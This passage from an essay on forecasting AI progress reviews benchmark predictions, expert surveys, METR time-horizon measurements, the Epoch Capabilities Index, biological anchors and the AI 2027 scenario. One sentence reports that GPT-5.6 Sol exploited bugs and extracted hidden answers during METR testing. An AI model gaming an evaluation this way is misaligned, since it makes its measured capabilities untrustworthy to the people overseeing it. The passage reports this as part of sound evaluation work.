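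Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, scored the next round, when the best results were 69.6 percent on MATH and 86.4 percent on MMLU. He had made his own forecasts after the first year's surprise, and both results fell near the middle of his range. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters badly underestimated MMLU again. In 2021 they had expected a MATH score of 52 percent by June 2025. The best score before 2025 was 94.8 percent, according to the Metaculus question that Barnett (2021) opened, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?*

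A larger test began in June 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They included specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or biology, as well as superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions. Over four stages they made forecasts and tried to persuade one another, with incentives for accuracy and good arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute reported the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk…* The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four questions about AI.

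| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress, superforecasters by more. But improvements in language models contributed to all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it did not beat the trend rule either.

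More recent forecasts have been closer, though some still underestimate progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, who predicted benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Their median was almost exactly right on a test of machine-learning research and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40 percent predicted, 40.7 actual). It was too low on cybersecurity tasks (62 percent predicted, 82 actual) and too high on a software engineering benchmark (88 percent predicted, 80.9 actual). Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews its author's predictions from mid-January. By early March, the forecast for the length of software tasks that AI could complete half the time already looked too low.

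### Why the errors changed direction

Simon's chess prediction was thirty years too early, even though it had a clear result and a deadline only ten years away. This counts against one possible explanation for forecasting errors, that people are too optimistic about distant events and too cautious about near ones.

Another possible explanation is that forecasters had grown cautious about technology in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's results are evidence against this, because the same people were too optimistic about green technology. AI researchers also don't seem to have become too cautious because of their field's early failures. If they had, the experts should have been more pessimistic about AI than the superforecasters, but they were less pessimistic.

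Some of the difference arises because certain cases get more attention than others. Simon's predictions are more famous than Shannon's, and an unexpected Olympiad medal gets more attention than slow progress on altered images. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a July 2021 review of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred, the opposite of the errors on MATH and MMLU.

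The most convincing explanation is that the two groups lacked different information. The Dartmouth organisers had no measure of how far they had to go, and they misjudged which tasks were hard. The forecasters of 2021 knew the tasks and how systems scored on them, but they underestimated how many improvements would arrive together. Before MATH scores rose to 69.6 percent, Steinhardt listed several possible sources of improvement and expected only some of them to materialise, but most did. He attributes roughly 60 percent of the gain to a larger and better-trained model and most of the rest to training on worked solutions. Yearly results also gave forecasters feedback that predictions of AGI lack, and those who used it improved quickly.

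AGI won't necessarily also come sooner than people expect. A system can reach a score years earlier than forecast and still be further from general intelligence than the score suggested, as happened with chess. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term risks. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. A more direct test of AGI forecasts will be the tournament question of whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent.

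### Predicting what AI can do and predicting its use

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. His advice assumed that software would read scans better than radiologists and that hospitals would then need fewer of them. The second prediction could be wrong even if the first was right, because radiologists also carry out procedures, advise other doctors and take legal responsibility for diagnoses.

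The tournament's forecasts about green technology failed in a similar way. Engineers already knew how to make hydrogen with renewable electricity and capture carbon dioxide from the air, but the forecasters misjudged cost and scale. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon capture in 2024 was 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 60 times. Adoption can also be faster than expected. Epoch AI's respondents predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion.

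In 1960, Simon separated his forecast of what machines would be able to do from his forecast of which jobs people would still hold in twenty years. He expected people to keep their greatest advantage in work that involved handling rough, irregular surroundings or dealing with others face to face. That forecast was far more accurate than his claim that machines would be able to do everything.

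## What surveys and forecasting panels show

Surveys can reach researchers who would never volunteer a date for AGI. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the best-known series, which asked AI researchers nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run a panel whose members answer new questions every month.

### How the AI Impacts surveys work

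AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI venues, rather than picking experts by reputation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) covers the 2016 survey, which went to 1,634 authors. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2023 survey, which expanded from two conferences to five conferences and a journal. The researchers found email addresses for 20,066 people. They first offered $50 to a small group, and when many more people replied than in an unpaid group, they offered it to everyone.

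Each respondent gets a random selection of the questions. A question about when AI will reach some milestone asks for three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points to estimate that person's probability for every year, and then average all the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50 percent. If one researcher gives HLMI a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2040 and another gives it 10 percent, their average for that year is 50 percent, although neither thinks the odds are even.

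| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that the fitted curves sometimes distort them. AI Impacts uses a gamma distribution, which has only two adjustable parameters and often cannot pass through all three points a respondent gave. One respondent gave a milestone a 90 percent chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve raised this to 99.98 percent. But when Adamczewski used curves that matched every answer exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed. The wording of the questions affects the forecast much more.

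### Why tasks and jobs got dates 69 years apart

HLMI requires machines to beat human workers at every task, and full automation of labour requires them to do so in every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that reached the first milestone should also have reached the second, or be very close. Yet in 2023 the researchers' combined forecast put the second milestone 69 years after the first. The gap was also more than 60 years in the two earlier surveys. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap does not come from asking different kinds of people.

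Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but the questions differ in more than their definitions. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for four (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may find the end of all human work harder to imagine. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science. In the preprint of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest two misreadings. Respondents may not have considered physical work unless a question mentioned jobs, or they may have given the date when employers would replace workers, despite an instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

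Another answer in the same survey fits neither date. Respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem. That would be in 2050, three years after they expected machines to do every task better than people.

Forecasts also depend heavily on how much the question requires AI to do. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance that within 25 years AI could automate 90 percent of the tasks people were then paid to do, and the same chance that it could automate 99 percent within 50 years. By these estimates, going from 90 to 99 percent takes as long as reaching 90 percent, so a forecast for AI that can do "every" task depends mostly on the hardest tasks.

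Readers seldom see both of the AI Impacts dates. Adamczewski found seven articles that cited the 2023 survey and gave at least one of them. Six gave only the date for HLMI, and one also gave the date for full automation. Adamczewski prefers to pool the answers to both questions and take the median at each year, which gives a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. Pooling prevents people from quoting whichever date suits them, but the result is a compromise between two contradictory answers.

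### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also asks each question in two forms. Half the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The other half estimate the chance of reaching it within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023 the first group put a 50 percent chance of HLMI 17 years away, around 2040, and the second group put it 34 years away, around 2057.

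The effect is already visible in the median answers, before any curve fitting:

| What the question asked | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| When will the chance reach 50%? | in 20 years | in 70 years |
| How likely is it within 20 years? | 30% | 2% |
| How likely is it within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (full automation)? | 50% | 10% |

Anyone who believed the first answer in the HLMI column would have to answer 50 percent in the second row, but the typical answer was 30 percent. Nobody knows which form of the question gives better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues weight the two equally, and the well-known date of 2047 depends partly on that choice. The wording would make little difference if respondents had firm beliefs about the date of HLMI, but many probably worked out an answer on the spot, since only 7.6 percent said they had thought extensively about when AI would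 become smarter than people.

### Who answers, and how much they disagree

Only 15 percent of the people contacted replied, so their views might be unrepresentative. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives reasons to think this bias is small. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were less likely to take part and expected HLMI about 11 years sooner, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the combined date slightly earlier.

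Surveys that recruit at specialist events have a worse problem, because the people who attend may expect AGI sooner than other researchers do. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, points out that 72 of the 170 respondents in a well-known survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom came from a conference on AGI, and that this group was the keenest to reply. Gruetzemacher and colleagues likewise got earlier and more confident forecasts at a conference on human-level AI than at two general ones. An open survey described in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* had a median date of 2030 for machines better than humans at every cognitive task. The date may be early partly because that definition leaves out physical work, but people who forecast AI for fun are also likely to expect a lot from it.

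A single date also hides how much researchers disagree. In the 2023 survey, 15 percent of respondents asked about the chance of HLMI within 20 years put it at 4 percent or lower, and another 15 percent put it at 75 percent or higher. Adamczewski found that probabilities for full automation of labour by 2080 clustered near zero and near one. The narrow band around the curve in the published chart shows how precisely the survey measured the average, not the range of opinion. Researchers may underestimate the disagreement, since only 10 percent thought they differed "a lot" from the typical AI researcher on the date of HLMI.

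Researchers' opinions also move together. The combined date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months to October 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Adding new publication venues to the survey does not explain the change, because respondents from the two original conferences gave similar answers to the rest. Over the same period, forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average. Distant dates have more room to move, but researchers seem to have changed their minds more about AI in general than about what it would do next. They had all seen the same few products, so their 2,778 answers are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements would be.

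Forecast dates have continued to change. In November 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. A news story about people who have changed their minds cannot show how many have done so, because measuring that requires asking the same people the same question twice.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

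The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in the summer of 2025 and plans to run it for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its first full report, lists computer scientists, economists and technologists among the panel's experts. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the eighth survey, from April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as an AI system on sale to the public that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that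 such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century. Multiplying the two medians gives only about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, and the chance would not pass 50 percent until the late 2050s. This is surprisingly late compared with the AI Impacts survey of 2023, because the LEAP definition should be easier to meet than HLMI. It leaves out physical work, allows some failures and lets the machine cost more than a person. But panellists also have to predict how other panellists will vote, and a majority may not accept that AGI exists until well after a system meets the definition.

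Asking panellists to predict votes has already led to one reporting mistake. An early LEAP question asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the answers as probabilities, including a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a critique from November 2025, pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is sure that 23 percent of panellists will choose "rapid" may think there is almost no chance that it will be the most popular answer. The institute corrected its report and its post *Introducing LEAP*. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, made a related complaint in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About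 ForecastBench* (2026). It said that a summary of a later LEAP survey made superforecasters sound more optimistic about AI forecasters than the full report did.

LEAP's advantage is that it tracks how individuals change their minds. It twice asked panellists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Over nine months, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Most people's ratings changed very little. Fifteen percent raised their rating by more than a point, and 11 percent lowered theirs by more than a point.

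In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected less of AI than the experts did, but by spring 2026 they expected some milestones sooner than the experts. One question used the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2037.

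### Forecasts that have already come due

Panellists also predicted the longest time horizon any AI would reach at the same 80 percent success rate by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Three days before the survey closed, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

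*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares many recent forecasts with results. Todd joined the LEAP forecasting panel in 2025 and forecast that the best score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath would be 32 percent at the end of 2026, higher than most panellists expected. The best score had reached 94 percent by September. Todd's forecast of 23 percent on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro for the end of 2026 was also well above the panel's average, but AI had reached 53 percent by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. Todd chose which forecasts to review, and the same advances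 in language models explain most of the surprises.

The largest error concerns mathematics. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. By October 2026, as Todd notes, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and in November mathematicians used it to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. The 2023 respondents had expected machines to be able to do every task slightly before a breakthrough of this kind, but machines still cannot. They were wrong about the order in which AI would master tasks as well as the speed. A researcher who thought in 2023 that AGI would need to come before such proofs must now conclude either that AGI is very close or that the proofs, like chess, require less general intelligence than they seemed to.

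### Whether better forecasters would help

If AI researchers are poor forecasters, people with better forecasting records, or AI systems, might be better at predicting when artificial general intelligence will arrive. The forecasting site Metaculus runs regular contests between professional forecasters and AI systems, called bots. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of such comparisons, reports that the professionals led by 11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024, then by 8.9, 17.7 and 20 in the next three quarters. The professionals won again in spring 2026, but narrowly. In the summer round, the best bots statistically tied with them, as Ben Wilson of Metaculus reported in December 2026 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Seven of the ten best bot makers in the spring were hobbyists, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, so building a good bot does not take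 a large laboratory.

On another test, ForecastBench, AI models had probably matched superforecasters by July 2026, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that on Metaculus in May, AI was approaching the combined forecast of the site's users but was still far behind the professionals. It also explains that a perfect record means nothing if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise. A contest can show only which forecaster is better on a given set of questions, so even the best forecaster of AGI might be inaccurate.

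The forecasting contests use questions that resolve within months. Over such a short period, most things change little, similar events have usually happened before, and a forecaster who reads the news carefully has a real advantage. None of this helps much in judging whether present methods can lead to AGI at all. Epoch AI gives the example of two well-informed forecasters: Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who expects it to take several decades. They disagree mainly about what rising benchmark scores will lead to, so next year's scores could match both their forecasts without settling their disagreement.

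Nobody can quickly test skill at long-range forecasting. Researchers can look up human forecasters' old predictions, but there are few good ones. They could ask a bot questions from 2006 and compare its answers with what happened, but its training data already contain the outcomes. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites this problem as a reason to doubt several claims that AI has beaten superforecasters, even though those claims concern much shorter periods.

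Better forecasters could still avoid some of the errors in the surveys. A careful forecaster would not predict that full automation of jobs will come decades after full automation of tasks, or give an event a 30 percent chance of happening within twenty years after giving it even odds over the same period. Bots are cheap enough to run that they could answer the same question in hundreds of wordings, which would expose such contradictions. But even a consistent forecaster may spread the probability of AGI's arrival over half a century, and would be right to do so if AGI depends on a discovery that could come in any year.

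## Extrapolating trends and modelling the path

The researchers in these surveys could give a date without explaining how they reached it. Forecasters who extend a trend or build a model have to write down their assumptions, so other people can see which assumptions the date depends on. Most of the recent forecasts of this kind start from the time horizon, a measure that METR introduced in 2025.

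### How METR measures a time horizon

Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out METR's method, which has four steps:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times.
2. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and software checks the results.
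3. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success at every task length. The 50 percent horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, and the 80 percent horizon is where it crosses 80 percent.
4. METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and estimates how long a doubling takes.

As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty. One way to write it is

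*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the 50 percent horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures that tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform*. These two numbers put *b* at about 0.8. If the curve held all the way down, GPT-5 would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. METR does not publish 99 percent horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

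METR warns against some common misreadings of time horizons in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long an AI can work unattended, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An AI with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

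In 2025, leading models such as OpenAI's o3 had a 50 percent horizon of around 110 minutes, meaning they could complete tasks that take a person that long about half the time. Wijk and colleagues found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time that year was about 135 days. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

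### From a week to a month

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will complete tasks that take a person a working month, or about 167 hours. A horizon of *h* hours must double log₂(167/*h*) times to reach that length. The table gives the wait from each model's release.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | Wait at 3.6 months per doubling | Wait at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), 12 hours at 50% success | 3.8 | 14 months | 27 months |
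| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), about 40 hours at 50% success | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| GPT-6 Astra, about 8 hours at 80% success | 4.4 | 16 months | 31 months |

The last row assumes that Astra's 80 percent horizon is a fifth of its 50 percent horizon, roughly the ratio for GPT-5. The dates run from spring 2027 to spring 2029. The wait from Astra's release more than doubles if we require 80 percent reliability instead of 50 percent, and nearly doubles if the pace drops back to one doubling every seven months.

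To get a date for AGI from any of these, a forecaster must also say what horizon an AGI would have, on which tasks and at what reliability.

### What the task set leaves out

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that software can check. Most jobs involve other people and results that are harder to judge, and METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. METR also times people who are new to each task, so a new hire could do a two-hour task in two hours, but someone who knew the project might need much less. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the use of the chart to argue that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers.

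METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential growth there, but horizons of very different lengths. The similar growth makes it more likely that the trend is general, but the horizon in software is a poor guide to the horizon in any other job.

Long tasks are also expensive to time. When METR (2026) released a larger task set in January, it had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size equals 1.2 doublings, or about four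 months of progress at the current pace. It would matter more if METR had overestimated the times for the hardest tasks by a larger factor than those for the easy ones, because that would change the trend as well.

A doubling of the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth in time horizons may have come from AI systems passing through this easier range.

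By early 2026 the best models also scored so high on the tasks that the test barely separated them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that METR's 12-hour estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon had a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs and extracted hidden answers so often that its estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

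METR's November update added longer tasks, but most of the human completion times for them are estimates. It also added a few tasks that require judgement. In one, AI systems had to design evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff considered none of the results good enough to use. METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier, according to Faisal, every model had been clearly below it. There are too few of these judgement tasks to estimate a trend.

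Evidence from inside AI companies suggests a large gap between the tests and ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google published about their employees' tasks. At 80 percent reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Critics replied that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies and that some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible.

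A constant gap would only delay the trend. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months each, AI would reach a given horizon on real work about a year and a half after reaching it on the tests. But Naam also found that the gap had roughly tripled since June. If it keeps growing, AI will improve more slowly on real work than on the tests, and the delay will grow too. Five months of data from two companies is not enough to tell whether the gap will keep growing.

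### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A forecaster can avoid depending on one set of tasks by combining many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, it places models and benchmarks on one scale, and a model can get a score without having taken every test. In a simple version, a model of ability *C* taking a benchmark of difficulty *D* has an expected score of

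1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known results together.

The best score rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before, and Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the first reasoning models and with more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward for correct answers. Epoch AI found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. If companies sped up progress by moving money into reinforcement learning, progress may slow once that spending can grow no faster than their total budgets.

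Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 when Anthropic released it in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record holder, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 169 according to the newsletter and 166 according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The record therefore rose by five or eight points in the nine or ten weeks between the two releases. At the average rate since September 2024, about 14 points a year, it would have risen by between two and three. About a week later, Epoch AI found that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2, so the jump was not due to a single unusual model. However, two results so close together cannot establish a faster trend.

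The index also hides differences between subjects. Lee reported that the first Astra beat Anthropic's Fable 5.1 overall but scored lower on software, 164 to 167. The scale has no natural unit either. An extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor, but the increase in usefulness could be large or small. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave the two models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the standard expected of an employee.

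### Biological anchors

Before researchers could extrapolate from time horizons, the most influential model forecast AI progress from its inputs. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a draft report that estimated when someone could afford enough computing power to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

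Cotra began by estimating how many operations the training would take with the algorithms of 2020, using comparisons with biology as "anchors". The lowest anchor was the number of operations a brain performs in the first thirty years of life, which is about 10²⁴ if it performs about 10¹⁵ per second. The highest was the number performed by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, which may be about 10⁴¹. The anchors in between were based on the size of the brain or the genome and on how much training a neural network of that size might need. Cotra gave each anchor a weight, then estimated how fast algorithms would improve, chips would get cheaper and companies would increase their spending. The combined forecast had a median of about 2050.

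Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that an AI would not use computing power the way a brain does, so the brain's total is weak evidence of how much an AI needs. He pointed out that Hans Moravec had made a similar calculation in 1988 and arrived at 2010. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied that the anchors were more useful for setting rough bounds than for finding a particular year. They give a reason to doubt that AGI must be centuries away, but the largest anchor is seventeen orders of magnitude above the smallest, so the median depends heavily on the weight given to each. In 2022 Cotra moved the median earlier, to about 2040.

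### Computing power and better algorithms

Cotra's model assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing power needed for a given result every two to three years. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient every year. At that rate, the computing power needed would halve in under five months.

Over six years, the two rates lead to very different estimates. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would have needed about 5 × 10²⁶ with the algorithms of 2020 if the computation required halved every two and a half years. If algorithms became six times as efficient every year, it would have needed about 5 × 10³⁰, nearly ten thousand times as many. Two forecasters who agreed about the brain and the price of chips could therefore still disagree about how far companies had already come towards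 AGI.

Outsiders also have trouble finding out how much computing power companies use. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the best in the world at the time. He wrote that public estimates had typically been too high and that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Outsiders who overestimate the computing power used to train a model will underestimate how much algorithms contributed to its capabilities.

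A shortage of chips might therefore slow progress less than an input-based model predicts. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test new algorithms. A long shortage could therefore slow algorithmic progress too, an effect that is left out of a model that treats computing power and algorithmic progress as independent.

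Even an accurate figure for training would not be enough to predict what a model can do. Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed limits on AI development using pretraining loss. This is a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and researchers can forecast it fairly well from the computing power used. Kaplan objected that it misses whatever a model learns in the later stage of reinforcement learning. The news site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists examples from his post, with scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index:

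| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | almost the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | almost the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | almost the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

In 2020 a forecaster could reasonably have used text prediction as a stand-in for general ability, but reinforcement learning later weakened the connection between them. GPT-4.5 predicted text much better than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

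### AI 2027

If algorithms drive progress and AI can help improve them, progress could speed itself up. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario built around this feedback. In the scenario, AI learns to do all the programming at a leading company in early 2027. This speeds up AI research, which produces AI that is better at research, and by the end of the year AI far surpasses humans.

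To estimate when this process would start, the group extended METR's trend and gave considerable weight to a "superexponential" version, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. The argument is that long tasks may need few skills beyond those needed for shorter ones. Someone who can manage a one-year project probably needs to learn little more to manage a two-year project.

The mathematics of this curve attracted the main criticism. Suppose that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time. The total time for an unlimited number of doublings is then

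4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

In June 2025, the blogger titotal pointed out that the model's time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months whether it starts at one minute or one week. Titotal argued that the curve's shape, which the data could not confirm, determined much of the result. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms but defended the possibility of superexponential growth, and the group later replaced the model.

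In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as they had predicted in their AI 2027 scenario. In July 2026 they revised this to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. The estimate depends on how they combine the predictions. When they counted each one separately in the first review, they got an average of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent.

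Like Kurzweil, the forecasters graded their own predictions, but they reported that they had been too optimistic about the speed of progress. One of their most important predictions can also be checked against METR's results. A commenter on tdo's post pointed out that, on the superexponential curve, the 80 percent horizon would reach about four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes in August 2025, and Mythos's was still only 3 hours and 6 minutes in the spring of 2026. The prediction was several months early, a small error compared with the decades that separate many forecasts of AGI.

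### The AI Futures Model

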